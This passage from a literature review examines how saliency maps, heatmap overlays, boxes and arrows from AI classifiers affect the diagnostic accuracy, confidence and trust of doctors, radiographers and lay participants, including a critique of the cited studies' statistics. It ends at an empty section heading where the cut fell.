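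Hong and colleagues suggest that the two styles complement each other. Readers notice red areas quickly but may ignore blue ones, whereas a line makes weak and strong findings equally prominent. Ignoring blue areas would be risky because, as they point out, the program's score does not properly reflect the probability of an abnormality.

After the last session, three of the five trainees preferred the combined display, one preferred the line and one the heatmap. The combined display got the highest ratings for being easy to see and interpret, but also for visual fatigue. Fatigue could matter more in a hospital, where radiologists read many images in a row, than it did in the experiment. The ophthalmologists in the 2019 study preferred outlines to clipped maps, perhaps because they could find the lesions without much help. Trainees may benefit more from a conspicuous mark.

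Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to their performance. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, tested three displays from another commercial program: text only, text with a confidence score, and text with both a score and an image overlay. Ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. Eight of them preferred the version with the overlay, but only the text-only version improved their performance. The area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that a reader rates an X-ray with a nodule as more suspicious than one without, was 0.82 without AI, 0.87 with text only, 0.77 with text and a score, and 0.80 with text, a score and the overlay.

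These figures don't show that the overlay harmed performance. Performance was lowest with the score but no overlay, and the published tests compare each display only with unaided reading. The estimates also differ greatly in precision, since the rise of 0.05 has a p value below 0.001 and the equally large fall has a p value of 0.46. The radiologists also had only 25 seconds per X-ray, which may have put the fuller displays at a disadvantage.

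### Fine and coarse maps of spinal fractures

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, address the question of precision more directly because they used Grad-CAM maps. Eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists looked for fractures on 18 spine X-rays, with a classifier's answer and a map to help them. The researchers computed some maps from the usual last convolutional layer, which gave broad regions, and others from the layer before it, which gave finer detail. Both levels of precision came from the same attribution method, unlike the point clouds and heatmaps at HEC Montréal.

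They also compared two colour schemes in separate groups of doctors. One group saw the ordinary red-blue gradient, which shows how important each pixel is regardless of the classifier's answer. The other saw a "semantic" scheme in which the whole map was red if the classifier found a fracture and blue if it didn't, with stronger colour for more important pixels. Medical experts in an earlier study had expected the semantic scheme to be more intuitive.

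Doctors diagnosed 4.1 percentage points more cases correctly with fine maps than with coarse ones (p = 0.044 after correction), and 4.9 points more with ordinary colours than with the semantic scheme (p = 0.001). The differences varied with experience:

| Doctors' experience | Gain from fine maps | Gain from ordinary colours |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 1.3 points (p = 0.672) | 9.7 points (p = 0.004) |
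| 5 years or more | 6.9 points (p = 0.037) | 4.1 points (p = 0.176) |

Müller concludes from this pattern that each feature affected only one group of doctors, and that visualisation seems to have little impact. The first conclusion is too strong, because the experienced doctors also did somewhat better with ordinary colours, and Famiglini and colleagues did not test whether the two groups differed from each other. The 16 doctors were divided by both experience and colour scheme, so some comparisons involve only a few people.

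Fine maps might have had an advantage because they were paired with easier X-rays. Nine of the X-rays always came with a fine map and the other nine always with a coarse one. Famiglini and colleagues dismiss this possibility because doctors' ratings of difficulty did not differ significantly between the two sets (p = 0.175), but that isn't good evidence that the sets were equally hard. The 16 doctors made 144 diagnoses with each kind of map, so the 4.1-point advantage amounts to about six diagnoses, which a single unusually easy X-ray could account for.

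The colour comparison used the same X-rays for everyone, but only the doctors who saw ordinary colours also received the classifier's answer in words. The others had to infer it from the colour of the map, and someone used to ordinary heatmaps could easily take blue to mean "unimportant" when it meant "no fracture". The semantic scheme might do just as well if the answer were written next to the map.

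The p values may also be unreliable, because Famiglini and colleagues used a resampling method that seems to have treated 16 doctors as a much larger sample. For the easier cases, they report a gain of 7 points from fine maps, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 9.2 points. That interval is too narrow to be credible with so few people, and it excludes the observed gain. The reported overall gain from ordinary colours, 4.9 points, is also inconsistent with the separate results for fine and coarse maps. The gain was 8.3 points with fine maps and 5.6 with coarse ones, and every doctor saw nine of each, so the overall gain should be about 7 points.

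Famiglini and colleagues think fine maps helped because they point to the exact landmarks that reveal a fracture. In one case, the fine map marked a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the coarse map mainly highlighted a part the fracture did not involve.

A follow-up with X-rays from the same collection gives this explanation little support. In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked four clinicians to mark the fractures on 27 X-rays and compared the marks with maps from a close relative of Grad-CAM. With the same classifier design as in the 2024 study, the coarse maps covered 27% of the marked area on average and the fine maps 5%. Fine maps would tend to cover less of any fracture because they highlight less of the image, but they also scored lower on intersection over union (3.8% against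 7.3%), which penalizes highlighting outside the marked area.

However, the clinicians barely agreed on where the fractures were. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.025, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pe and colleagues therefore had no reliable standard for judging the maps, and the reason for the fine maps' apparent advantage is still unclear.

### Decision confidence in the fracture study

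The doctors in the fracture study also rated their confidence in each diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. Famiglini and colleagues report that confidence was higher on average with fine maps. The difference was clear only in the group with semantic colours, where the confidence intervals for the two medians did not overlap. They show these results in a chart, without figures for the size of the difference.

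Confidence and accuracy did not rise together. In the semantic group, fine maps clearly raised confidence, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, which was not significant (p = 0.373). In the group with ordinary colours, accuracy rose by 5.5 points (p = 0.037) without a clear rise in confidence. This is weak evidence, given the problems with the X-rays and the statistics, but it is a reason not to infer accuracy from confidence or the reverse. Famiglini and colleagues don't separate confidence in correct diagnoses from confidence in wrong ones, so we can't tell whether fine maps improved calibration.

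The doctors rated their confidence in their own diagnoses, not in the classifier, although the researchers interpret the higher ratings as a sign of physicians' trust in AI-assisted tools. The ratings would also be more useful as evidence about decision confidence if they could be compared with ratings given before the doctors saw a map. The study may have collected these, since a diagram of the procedure includes an initial judgement before the final one, and the paper counts 576 evaluations, twice the 288 that 16 doctors and 18 cases would produce. If so, the researchers could calculate how much the doctors' confidence changed after they saw each kind of map.

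### Colour for clinicians, greyscale for radiologists

A survey at a South Korean hospital suggests that no single style will suit every doctor. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) questioned doctors who had been using both an earlier and a later version of the chest X-ray program from Hong's experiment. Of the 78 clinicians who completed the survey, 59% preferred a colour heatmap, while 69% of the 13 radiologists preferred greyscale.

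The second percentage represents nine people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two groups, so the split could be due to chance. The doctors also saw the two colour schemes in different versions of the program. Version 2 used colour and detected three types of abnormality, while version 3 used greyscale, detected nine types and gave each its own score. More than 80% of each group preferred version 3 overall, so many clinicians must have liked the newer program despite its greyscale heatmap.

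Shin and colleagues also asked the doctors how much they trusted the program's results. Trust averaged 64.9% among clinicians and 66.5% among radiologists. These ratings concern the program as a whole, so they don't show how either heatmap affected trust, but the two groups evidently did not differ much in trust despite their different preferences.

### Overlays that doctors can switch on and off

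The doctors at this hospital first saw the original X-ray and could scroll down to a marked copy. Radiologists in Thailand have asked for something similar. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts there. Many of the radiologists wanted to form their own impression before seeing the program's output, and some asked for a heatmap they could switch on and off over the original. One wanted the marked image to be the same size as the original, so that doctors could see exactly which area the program had marked.

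The participants described systems they already knew, and the interviewers did not show them any displays, so their requests draw on experience but not on a comparison. One radiologist said a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw." That could refer to confidence in the program, the diagnosis, or both.

A switch like this, which Sundararajan and colleagues had also mentioned, would avoid most of the trade-off between overlaid and separate displays, because the doctor can inspect the same spot with and without the colour. The two views have to line up exactly, or the doctor must search for the matching place, as with a separate map. The doctor also has to remember the mark after switching it off, but only briefly and at a fixed position on the screen.

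In the fracture study, doctors could move a slider across the image to reveal either the bare X-ray or the version with the map. Its results are therefore a poor guide to permanent overlays, where a fine-grained map might hide the details it is meant to point out.

Switching also changes when doctors see the marks, which could affect them as much as the layout does. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray. Since the boxes always came first, some of the extra time may reflect a lack of practice.

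The three radiologists did worse with boxes than without them when the boxes were misplaced. On 12 normal X-rays with a misplaced box, they gave 23 correct answers out of 36, compared with 31 when they read the same X-rays without boxes. One radiologist accounted for five of the eight additional errors. Matsumoto and colleagues did not test a display that can be switched on and off, but an overlay that starts switched off would let doctors form a first opinion before seeing a false mark. The mark might still change their minds afterwards.

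An experiment on switchable overlays would need to control the order in which people see the images. If one group saw an overlay from the start and another read the bare X-ray before switching it on, a difference in confidence could come from either the switch or the first look. To separate the two, every participant would read the bare image and rate their confidence, then rate it again after seeing a permanent overlay, a switchable overlay or a separate map. The closest existing evidence is the online experiment at HEC Montréal, in which people had a clean photograph beside every map and were still more confident with overlays. However, those participants were identifying everyday objects and didn't have to switch anything to see the clean photograph.

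The switch also adds work. One AI expert in the Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviews objected to even one extra click, because a doctor who repeats a task 100 times has to make 100 extra clicks. Busy doctors may leave the overlay on all day or never open it, and either habit would remove the benefit of having both views.

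## Heatmap overlays shown to radiographers and doctors

Several experiments have added an overlay to a medical image, or to an AI's diagnosis of one, and recorded how readers' answers changed. Some also recorded readers' trust in the AI or confidence in their own decisions. None compared an overlay with a separate map, so they show only the effect of adding an overlay.

### An overlay before the AI's diagnosis

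Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Each participant viewed three X-ray examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21, with at least two images per examination. For each image, they first said whether they saw an abnormality, then answered again after a Grad-CAM overlay appeared. After the last image in each examination, they read the AI's diagnosis and its percentage certainty, and gave a final answer for the whole examination.

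| Accuracy | Image alone | After the overlay | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Students | 49.9% | 45.6% | 54.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | 57.4% | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| Everyone, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Everyone, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Participants started out barely better than chance, which was 50%. Poor viewing conditions probably contributed, since 40 of them used a phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation.

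Overall accuracy hardly changed after the overlay, but students' accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. The overall figure after the overlay may be too high, because the counts for the two groups add up to 362 correct answers out of 742, while the row for everyone lists 383. Based on the groups' counts, overall accuracy fell from 51.7% to 48.8%.

Accuracy fell most clearly on the nine examinations that contained an abnormality. With both groups weighted equally, it dropped from 65.9% to 57.6% (p = 0.015) on these examinations and rose slightly on normal ones. Participants therefore seem to have become more inclined to answer "no abnormality". The overlay appeared without the AI's answer, so participants who had spotted a fracture may have started to doubt that finding when the heatmap highlighted another area.

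Students said the overlay had changed their mind in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Because the question was yes-or-no, each change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If these reports match the actual answers, students went from right to wrong in about 14% of cases and from wrong to right in about 10%. Among the qualified radiographers, the two kinds of change were roughly equally common. The AI's diagnosis changed minds more often, in 32.7% of cases for students and 19.3% for radiographers.

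Everyone saw the overlay before reading the written diagnosis, so the results are not enough to conclude that the diagnosis helped and the overlay did not. Also, nobody looked at the bare image a second time without the overlay, and a second look might have changed some answers by itself.

The final answer also covered the whole examination, while the first two each covered a single image. Because a fracture can be invisible from one angle and obvious from another, some of the eight-point gain after the diagnosis could come from having seen every view. Rainey and colleagues asked participants for another answer after they had seen all the images again but before they read the diagnosis. That answer would have been the right baseline for the effect of the diagnosis, but the researchers left it out of the analysis.

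The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations (57%). Calling every examination normal would have been right just as often. (The sample sizes in the statistical tests imply 13 right and 8 wrong, so the researchers may have counted one examination differently.) The network had performed well on its laboratory test images, but the study deliberately used it on clinical images where it performed badly. In one case, it gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. The results are a useful warning about poor systems, but overlays from a better network might mark fractures more reliably and help readers more.

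On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell during the study from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. This fall was appropriate, given how inaccurate the AI was. Participants never learned the correct answers, so they must have judged the AI by other signs, such as whether it agreed with them or marked sensible places.

It is unclear how much the overlay contributed to the fall in trust, because participants did not rate their trust again until they had seen both the overlay and the diagnosis. They gave their first rating before seeing anything from this AI, so it probably reflected their view of such systems in general. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, and the researchers did not test whether the fall was statistically significant.

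In a smaller study of mammograms, radiologists also saw the heatmap before the AI's answer. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. Their accuracy was 75.0% unaided and 75.3% with the heatmap (p = 0.839). It reached 77.8% once they also saw the AI's answer and its certainty (p = 0.045).

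The accuracy of 75.3% is inconsistent with the sensitivity of 76.3% and specificity of 76.7% that the paper gives for the heatmap. Accuracy has to lie between the other two, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The heatmap seems to have done little good, since 55% of the changes radiologists made on the basis of the heatmap alone were wrong.

Three of the four radiologists valued the heatmap as a way to check the AI's output, and the more experienced ones said this raised their confidence in the AI. They had found the maps unintuitive at first because the highlighted areas lay mostly along the edges of the lesion. All four said the AI's stated certainty affected their trust. A certainty of 70–80% with a plausible heatmap was enough to make them revise their first answer.

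Jungmann and colleagues prepared each heatmap both as a separate picture and as an overlay on the mammogram, but did not compare the two. A larger study using the same materials could test directly whether the overlay makes radiologists more confident in the AI.

### Maps and written explanations when the AI is wrong

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared maps with written explanations in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. Most had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

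Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a short text describing the evidence for 20, and with both the map and the text for 20. They went through these four blocks in random order, which avoids the main weakness of the radiographers' study. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time. They told participants that each block used a different AI, although all four used the same classifier.

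Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can be correct even if the AI's answer is wrong, for example when a map marks a real shadow on the lung that the AI has attributed to the wrong disease. In this study, "correct" therefore means that a map makes medical sense, whether or not it accurately shows what influenced the network.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays overall, but it did when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Adding the map to the text seems to have made people more willing to reject a wrong answer.

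The effect of maps on accuracy depended on whether their quality matched the correctness of the AI's answer. When a good map came with a wrong answer, or a poor map with a right one, people were 4.9 points less accurate with the map than with no explanation. When quality and correctness matched, text and map together raised accuracy by either 6.3 or 4.3 points over no explanation (the paper gives both figures). People were also 4.5 points more accurate with the combination than with the map alone, so a well-matched map by itself raised accuracy by at most about 2 points.

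Poorly matched maps thus seem to have done more harm than well-matched maps did good. This is tentative, because each participant saw only about six wrong suggestions with each display, and the researchers then split these by explanation quality. The p value for the 4.9-point loss is below 0.05 but is not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not match their results with it. They judged the AI with maps to be 17% less accurate on average than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. They ranked maps last of the four displays, slightly below no explanation. They had more confidence in the system with text than with maps, but were most likely to accept its mistakes when shown text alone.

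Kayser and colleagues also measured how often people chose "definitely present" over "maybe present", a rough measure of decision confidence. This did not vary significantly with the type of explanation. The measure only covers cases where people accepted the AI's suggestion, since the "not present" option had no degrees, so it does not capture increased certainty that the AI was wrong.

### Dermatologists' trust and confidence

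*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) is the best-known medical evidence that explanations raise confidence. In the study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles in close-up photographs. Each clinician judged the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart, first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation.

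The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2% when the explanation was added, not a significant further gain (p = 0.34). But compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own decisions by 12.25% and their trust in the AI by 17.52%.

These percentages make the effects sound larger than they were. On a scale from 1 to 10, confidence rose from about 7.52 to 7.78 and trust from about 6.72 to 6.95, based on averages published elsewhere in the paper. Both increases were roughly a quarter of a point, or 3.5%.

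The mismatch probably arose because Chanda and colleagues calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages, which gives too much weight to ratings that start low. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, although the mean rating stays at 6.

Even the quarter of a point may not come entirely from the explanation. As in the radiographers' study, everyone saw the displays in the same order. The clinicians saw the explanation on their third look at each lesion, so familiarity could have made them more confident. A group that saw the plain diagnosis in both the second and third rounds would have shown how much familiarity contributed.

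The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when it gave explanations, with agreement rising from 77.1% to 79.5% of its diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This second increase was not significant (p = 0.126), but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so a substantial increase in accepted errors remains possible.

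The explanation shown to the clinicians combined outlines around the areas that had most influenced the network, text naming the features it had detected there, such as "thick reticular or branched lines", and wording that described the evidence for each feature as strong or weaker. The researchers acknowledge that they can attribute the effect only to this combination.

Judging by their other results, the wording about certainty probably did little to raise trust, which averaged 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it was not. The text may have mattered more. When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was higher if the AI named the same features the clinician had chosen in the first round (correlation 0.23). For moles the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because the AI often gave "melanoma simulator" as its reason, which many clinicians disputed.

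The paper reports no separate result for the outlines, so they may have contributed nothing to the rise in trust. The chest X-ray study makes this more plausible, because its participants thought better of the AI when it gave written reasons than when it gave maps. Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning dermatologists to see only the outlines or only the text.

Chanda and colleagues chose outlines because the two dermatologists who advised them disliked heatmaps. The colours hid the lesion, and the dermatologists found it tedious to keep switching between the heatmap and the clean photograph. They also rejected a version that slightly darkened the skin outside the outlines, because it made those areas harder to assess. Two advisers are too few to represent the profession, but Sundararajan and colleagues had anticipated their complaint.

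*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with eye tracking, did find a gain in accuracy. Its 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explainable AI than with a standard one, a difference of less than half an image per person. The study again compared a detailed explanation with none, so it doesn't show whether marking regions caused the gain.

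### Arrows and boxes added to a diagnosis

Simpler marks add no extra text, so the overlay's effect is easier to isolate. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays also had arrows marking the relevant area. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist had prepared all the advice, including the arrows.

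Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the 106 radiologists (p = 0.120). The researchers conclude that non-specialists benefited more. This is plausible because many radiologists already got nearly everything right, but they report no test of whether the two gains differ. The analysis also covers only six cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

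The arrows changed physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by no more than 0.1 points on a seven-point scale in either group, and the change was not significant. Gaube and colleagues had expected the arrows to make physicians surer about accepting or rejecting the advice. Labelling the source of the advice had a larger effect on radiologists, who were 0.32 points more confident when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a colleague.

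All the advice in this study was correct, so physicians gave the right answer whenever they agreed with it. Their gain in accuracy therefore also means that they relied on the advice more. Arrows might increase agreement with wrong advice just as much, which would make physicians less accurate when the AI was wrong.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, looked for diabetic retinopathy in sets of 60 retinal photographs. They worked without help, with the AI's answer and certainty, or with both plus up to 12 boxes on the image. The researchers selected the images so that the AI was right on 45 of the 60 and wrong on the other 15.

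| | No AI | AI's answer | AI's answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy on mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The boxes made the doctors about four seconds faster per image than the AI's answer alone. They may also have improved accuracy on mild disease, where the signs are small and easy to miss, but the 11.6-point difference from the AI's answer alone was not significant (p = 0.13). Doctors' confidence in their own grading did not rise, and if anything fell slightly.

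The boxes came from an unusual network that scores many small patches of the photograph separately and averages those scores to reach its answer, so the boxes show evidence the network actually used. In a separate check, 96% of the boxes contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked. Grad-CAM maps are rarely this precise, which may be why the boxes did better than most heatmaps.

When the AI was wrong, the boxes had no detectable effect on accuracy. With six doctors and 15 wrong AI answers per set, the study could have detected only a large effect. The statistical tests also assume that the judgements are independent, although each doctor made 60 per set, so the p values are probably too small.

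In the chest X-ray study by Tang and colleagues, eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with an overlay, although it did not measurably improve their performance. According to a summary of the experiment, the program displayed its score and overlay only when it had found something, so in that condition an X-ray without an overlay meant that the AI had found nothing. If the AI had overlooked a nodule, the missing overlay could have been as persuasive as a misplaced one.

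### Why the results differ

Four of these studies measured accuracy at each step, so we can compare how much the marks and the AI's answer each changed it. The figures for marks cover heatmaps, boxes, and the outlines with text in the melanoma study:

| | AI alone | Readers alone | Change with marks | Change with the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | 57% | 52.2% | +0.6 | +7.8 |
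| Jungmann and colleagues | 73% | 75.0% | +0.3 | +2.5 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 81% | 66.2% | +0.9 | +6.1 |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | 75% | 61.1% | +2.8 | +14.7 |

In all four studies, the AI's answer improved accuracy more than the marks did, perhaps partly because of the order in which they were shown. Radiographers and mammogram readers saw the marks before the answer that the marks were meant to explain. Dermatologists and ophthalmologists saw the answer first, which left less room for the marks to improve accuracy.

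The benefit also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the readers. The mammogram AI was no better than the radiologists, so they had little to gain by following it. The retinal AI was 14 points more accurate than the ophthalmologists working alone, and they gained the most. A study may therefore find no benefit from an overlay because the AI was weak or the readers didn't need its help.

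People may also respond to an AI's accuracy without knowing how accurate it is. Medical Xpress (2023) describes an experiment in which readers looked for lung cancer on X-rays with either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy AI, without being told that there were two. Those with the better AI improved more and changed their answers more often. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, shows an X-ray that a radiologist with 16 years of experience had read as normal, on which this AI displayed a coloured map of a suspected nodule and put the probability at 89%.

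The readers in that experiment may have recognised the better AI partly from the areas its map highlighted. But the published accounts do not describe a group without maps, so the AI's answers alone could have been enough. The result is still reassuring about reliance, because people followed the AI more when it was more accurate. It also suggests why radiographers lost trust in an AI that was wrong almost half the time, while dermatologists gained some in one that was right on about four images out of five.

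Expertise seems to have opposite effects in different studies. Arrows helped non-radiologists at least as much as radiologists, while the explanations for melanoma helped experienced dermatologists slightly more (correlation 0.2). The kind of explanation may account for this, since anyone can follow an arrow, but a phrase such as "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin" helps only readers who know what these features look like and mean. Inexperienced readers are also easier to sway. When the AI was wrong, the radiography students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points between their first and last answers, and the qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3 points.

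For calibration, it matters most whether a map exposes the AI's errors or makes them more convincing. A map is unlikely to expose an error if the AI used the right part of the image but misclassified it. In the retinal study, two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the AI had wrongly labelled as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities related to the disease, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A doctor who checked only whether the boxes contained real abnormalities would have accepted many of these errors.

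More precise maps may not solve this problem. They show more clearly what the AI responded to, and if that is a real but harmless spot, a wrong diagnosis may look better supported than it would with a vague heatmap. Readers would also need to know how much evidence a diagnosis requires, which a map of locations doesn't show.

Chanda and colleagues recorded the dermatologists' trust and confidence for every image and published the data, but their article doesn't report the changes separately for right and wrong diagnoses. Anyone could calculate these from the data to check whether the explanation improved the dermatologists' calibration.

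## Saliency maps against no maps on everyday photographs

The HEC Montréal experiments always showed a map, and the clinical studies rarely isolate a map's effect on confidence. Experiments with everyday photographs compare maps with no maps more directly, and they give little reason to think that simply showing a map raises confidence. In one, maps made no detectable difference to how certain people were about their own forecasts. In another, people trusted the classifier less with three common kinds of map than with no explanation.

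### Forecasting a classifier's answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict a classifier's output on 14 photographs. For seven photographs, they predicted whether the classifier would report a cat, and for the other seven, a horse. To help them with each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results. The classifier had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where it was absent.

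Half the participants also saw an attribution map for each example. Independently, half saw a bar chart of the classifier's ten highest scores, in a 2 × 2 design. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score for a label back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each map appeared separately, next to its example. The photograph that participants had to judge never had a map.

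People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph out of 14. The scores had no significant effect.

It is possible to work out roughly where the gain came from. The paper gives the accuracy for each kind of result across all participants, and its conclusion gives figures for the classifier's mistakes that appear to describe the people with maps. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

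| | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts, classifier right | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Correct forecasts, classifier missed the animal | 43.8% | 29.6% |
| Correct forecasts, classifier reported an absent animal | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| Forecasts that the classifier would be right | 64.7% | 69.9% |

If this reconstruction is right, maps helped people anticipate the classifier's mistakes but not its successes. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about the different kinds of result, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included no photographs for which the classifier correctly reported no animal.

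After each forecast, participants rated their confidence in it on a four-point scale. The typical answer was "slightly confident", and the four groups did not differ significantly (H(3) = 1.130, p = 0.770). H measures how far apart the groups' ratings are and averages about 3 when four groups differ only by chance, so these ratings were closer together than chance alone usually produces.

A sample of 64 can easily miss a small effect, but this result is evidence against a moderate one. If maps had shifted confidence by half a standard deviation, which is about the size of the overlay effect in the online experiment at HEC Montréal, an H of 1.13 or lower would occur only about one time in 20.

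This doesn't contradict the HEC Montréal finding, because Alqaraawi's participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, not in the system. Someone who notices that the classifier misses horses without visible legs might be very sure that it will miss the next one, and so give the highest rating on Alqaraawi's scale and the lowest on Karran's. A map could move many people in this direction and many others in the opposite direction without changing average decision confidence.

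The forecasts themselves are better evidence of confidence in the system. Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9% because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. According to the reconstructed figures, people with maps expected success about five percentage points less often than people without them, though they were still much too optimistic. Nobody has tested whether this difference is statistically significant, and with 32 people in each group it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, maps improved calibration by lowering confidence in the system.

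Maps also changed what people thought the classifier used. When participants listed the features they believed mattered, 83.9% of those listed by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without maps the figure was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned general qualities such as the background or colour. This is a drawback if the classifier fails because a photograph is too dark, as a map can't highlight darkness as such.

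### Lower trust with maps than without

In *CX-ToM*, Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked people how much they trusted the classifier, and included a group that saw no explanations. They mainly wanted to introduce a new kind of explanation, which names the features that would have to change for the network to give another answer. For example, adding stripes would change "dog" to "thylacine". They compared this with several kinds of attribution map.

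Participants first studied 25 photographs along with the network's answers. One group saw only the answers, while every other group also saw one kind of explanation. All participants then saw eight new photographs, without answers or explanations, and predicted the network's answer for each. Each group had 12 laypeople, recruited from a university's psychology subject pool, and the researchers repeated the experiment with groups of five people who had trained image classifiers. The description of the procedure leaves out whether the maps were laid over the photographs or placed beside them.

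Participants rated their trust lower, on a scale from 0 to 9, with CAM, its successor Grad-CAM, or SmoothGrad than with no explanation. Akula and colleagues show these ratings in a chart and report no statistical test of the difference. With 12 people per group, a few sceptics could have produced this gap.

The paper's other trust measure is easy to confuse with these ratings. What Akula and colleagues call "justified trust" is a score for predicting the network's behaviour, so it measures understanding and not an attitude. On this measure, laypeople with maps did *better* than those without:

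| Explanation | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| CAM | 24.0% | 37.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Akula and colleagues write that these maps did not differ significantly from no explanation. This is plausible for CAM and Grad-CAM but doubtful for SmoothGrad among laypeople. They label the margins, 2.7 points for no explanation and 2.9 for SmoothGrad, as standard deviations. But with eight test photographs, each answer is worth 12.5 points, so individual scores could hardly vary so little. The margins are probably standard errors. If so, the 16.2-point gap between the two is about four times its standard error.

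People who saw SmoothGrad maps seem to have understood the network better and trusted it less. The lower trust could be healthy if the maps showed them faults they couldn't see from the network's answers alone. The maps may instead have annoyed them, since laypeople rated SmoothGrad's usefulness at only 2.2 out of 9. Separate trust ratings for photographs that the network got right and wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

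An older experiment shows that a fall in trust can be the right outcome. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so that it learned to detect snow. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and again after seeing explanations of them. Their trust fell after they saw the explanations, as the researchers had intended.

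The effect of maps on trust should therefore depend on the classifier. A map that reveals a classifier is relying on snow should lower trust, while a map of a sound classifier may raise it. An experiment that averages over both could find no effect even if the maps worked perfectly.

### Three methods on three backgrounds

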